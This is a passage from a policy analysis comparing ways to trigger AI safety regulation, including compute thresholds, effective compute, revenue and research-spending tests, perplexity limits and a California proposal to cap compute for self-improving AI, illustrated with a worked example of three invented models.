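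Capability tests do poorly on California's practical criteria. A developer cannot test a model before training it, and scaling laws predict average error much better than they predict particular abilities. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems before performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps occur because the tests count nearly correct answers as wrong. But the jumps would still matter for a law that depends on whether a model can complete a cyberattack, since partial progress would not count there either.

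The results also depend on who does the testing and how hard they try. A model may fail at a task with a simple prompt but succeed with better tools or a thousand attempts. Developers also choose and pay their auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). State officials could assign the auditors instead, an option that a California review recommended considering.

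A law that applies only to models with dangerous capabilities is also circular, because a developer has to test its model to find out whether the law requires testing. A developer that would rather not know could skip the tests. A legislature can avoid this by using a trigger that is easier to measure to decide who must test. For this reason, Heim and Koessler exclude capability evaluations from the first stage and use them at the second.

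The AI Act's rebuttable presumption comes close to this arrangement, but the act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. As those models improve, a provider could argue that its own model is far behind them, even if it can do everything that worried lawmakers two years earlier. A capability threshold stays useful against a particular danger only if the law defines the capability in absolute terms.

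#### Adjusting compute for efficiency

Heim and Koessler also discuss effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for the quality of its methods. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP and methods five times as efficient as an agreed baseline, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold in these units would not become obsolete just because everyone's methods improved.

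The factor of five is hard to establish. Researchers cannot agree on the industry's average gain to within a factor of ten, and a single developer's methods are usually secret. Some gains also depend on scale, so the factor changes with the baseline. A statute would have to name a reference recipe and require someone to run it at several scales. Effective compute is useful for research on thresholds, but it is too open to dispute to decide whether a company has broken the law.

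### Company-level tests

A company's size is much easier to establish. The company knows last year's revenue before it begins a training run, and outsiders can check audited accounts. Better training methods do not lower revenue, so a revenue test continues to cover the largest companies.

A trigger based on the developer also avoids some disputes about whether individual models are covered. California requires a transparency report only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the state instead required every large AI developer to report on its most capable models, those models would be covered even if efficient training kept them below the compute threshold.

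Revenue alone is a poor trigger. It could cover a supermarket chain with a harmless customer-service model and miss a research company that raises billions of dollars before it sells anything. The threshold is also open to political bargaining. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that amendments to SB 53 raised the revenue threshold for a large developer in response to opposition.

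A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, includes several measures of a company's commitment to AI:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Market valuation, with AI a substantial part of the business | $10 billion |
| Capital raised for AI development | $1 billion |
| Annual spending on AI research and development | $500 million |
| Annual revenue from products or services that use AI | $500 million |
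| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP, or an adjusted figure set by a commission |
| Employees working on AI | 500 |

A trigger based on research spending would be better targeted than one based on revenue because it would include a well-funded company with no product. But research spending is harder to verify, because accountants have to decide which engineers and chips count as research, and private companies don't have to publish the result. A valuation can change within hours, and headcount may become less useful if AI systems do more of the work.

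The measure also has a capability requirement. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes what appears to be the same proposal as covering companies that do substantial AI research in California, meet specified scale thresholds and control systems above a capability threshold set by a new state commission. Requiring both scale and capability would exclude large companies with ordinary models, but it would also exclude small companies with dangerous ones, and two years of efficiency gains would make such small companies more common.

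Before its 2026 amendments, New York's law required a model to exceed $100 million in compute costs as well as the FLOP threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two conditions would have been nearly equivalent. But if performance per dollar doubles in two years, the same money will buy about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A fixed cost threshold therefore exempts larger training runs as chips improve, while better methods also make each operation more effective.

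### Limits on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may advance and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring this advance by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of a model's average error in predicting text, called its loss. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, which means it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

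Perplexity reflects improvements in pre-training that a FLOP count misses. If a developer switches from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling and reaches the same loss with less compute, the FLOP count falls but the perplexity stays the same, so a limit on perplexity would treat both models alike.

Developers can also forecast loss from smaller runs, which makes it more predictable than a capability test. Loss is harder to verify, because an outside examiner needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, and every developer must use the same text. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison would have to convert loss per token to loss per character. The text must also stay secret, or a developer could choose training data to influence the score.

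Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The gap in capability between GPT-4o and o3, despite their similar pretraining losses, supports the first point. The third is especially important for a legal trigger, because a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and then improve the model in ways that barely change its perplexity. After two years, the limit might have held back pretraining while capabilities continued to rise.

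Perplexity could still be useful as a required disclosure. Combined with training compute, it would give regulators some evidence of how quickly initial training is becoming more efficient.

### California's review and limits on research compute

California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for a broader approach on November 18, 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency had prepared them with four outside experts after a series of incidents involving AI agents. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have the power to order a dangerous system to shut down (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

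Standards for every AI company would still apply when efficiency gains let developers train models with less than 10^26 FLOP. But identical requirements for a two-person startup and a leading developer would be hard to justify, so the state would still need a way to decide who faces the strictest ones. For example, Lost Coast Outpost reports that developers of "large AI systems" would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, a requirement that will need a definition of "large".

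The review also recommends that the state require companies to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and that the state have authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. These measures apply to the research that produces efficiency gains, which a threshold for finished models does not cover.

On December 7, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill with such a cap. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it would limit the share of compute that the largest developers can devote to self-improving AI. These developers would also have to wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Companies would publish monthly reports on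 how they divide compute between safety work and advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.

Limiting the share of compute a developer may use for this work does not limit the total amount. If the limit is 20% and the developer's total compute grows 3.4-fold a year, the permitted amount is about 11.6 times larger after two years. A company could also raise its allowance by buying more chips to serve customers. Quarterly reviews could correct for growth, but they would make it harder for developers to plan.

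The categories also overlap. A coding model trained for customers can help the developer's own researchers, and a safety experiment may reveal a more efficient training method. An evaluator would need detailed internal records to decide what counts. Coverage is also unclear. Becker said that the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them, and a developer could not know in advance whether it was covered unless the state published a clear way to measure speed.

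Even a well-enforced cap might not stop efficiency gains, since Barnett found that many past innovations took little compute to develop. The cap might work better against the recent acceleration at companies such as Anthropic, where AI systems appear to be doing more of the research. It is best seen as a way to slow the efficiency gains that make thresholds obsolete, so lawmakers would still need another trigger for regulating the models themselves.

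### Three models under each trigger

These triggers can give very different results for the same models, as this invented example shows. Assume that a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP with ordinary 2026 methods, and that each of the three models is its developer's largest.

| | Efficient frontier model | Large but weak model | Small developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^24 |
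| Efficiency compared with ordinary methods | 5 times | One quarter | Equal |
| Equivalent compute with ordinary methods | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Perplexity | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Developer's annual revenue | $10 billion | $700 million | $20 million |
| Annual spending on AI research | $4 billion | $300 million | $8 million |

Only the efficient frontier model has the dangerous ability in 2026. Suppose the small developer trains a new model in 2028, again with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the run is equivalent to one that uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP with 2026 methods, so the new model has the ability too.

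| Trigger | Efficient model | Weak model | Small model, 2026 | Small model, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Has the dangerous ability* | *Yes* | *No* | *No* | *Yes* |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | No | No |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 10^26 FLOP, reduced tenfold each year | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| One tenth of the largest run | No | Yes | No | No |
| Test for the dangerous ability | Yes | No | No | Yes |
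| Revenue above $500 million | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Research spending above $500 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| Perplexity below 6 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Research-compute cap on the five fastest labs | Probably | No | No | No |

Under California's current definitions, only the developer of the weak model has any duties, and because its revenue exceeds $500 million, it has the heaviest ones. The European threshold covers both large developers, though the provider of the weak model could try to rebut the presumption.

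The perplexity result for 2028 assumes that initial training improved only threefold a year and that the rest of the gain came from post-training. The small developer's initial training would then be equivalent to at most 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP with 2026 methods. That is less than the weak model's 5 × 10^25, so the 2028 model's perplexity would still be above 6.3. The last column would change more fundamentally if all training improved only threefold a year. The 2028 model would then lack the dangerous ability, and reducing the threshold tenfold each year would have imposed duties on a harmless model.

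The research spending threshold sorts the three 2026 models correctly, but only because of the budgets chosen for this example. If the weak model's developer had spent $600 million, it would have crossed the threshold too. The capability test is right in every column because the example assumes that someone runs it and that it works.

A two-stage law can supply that missing step. In 2026, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would require both large developers to test their models. The weak model would pass, leaving its developer with only light duties, while the efficient model's developer would take on the stricter ones. To cover the small developer's 2028 model, regulators would have to lower the first threshold to below 4 × 10^24 FLOP by that year. A run of that size costs about $4.5 million at today's prices, so the required test would have to be cheap enough for a company with $20 million in revenue.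 The state could run the test itself, or pay for it with fees from the largest developers.
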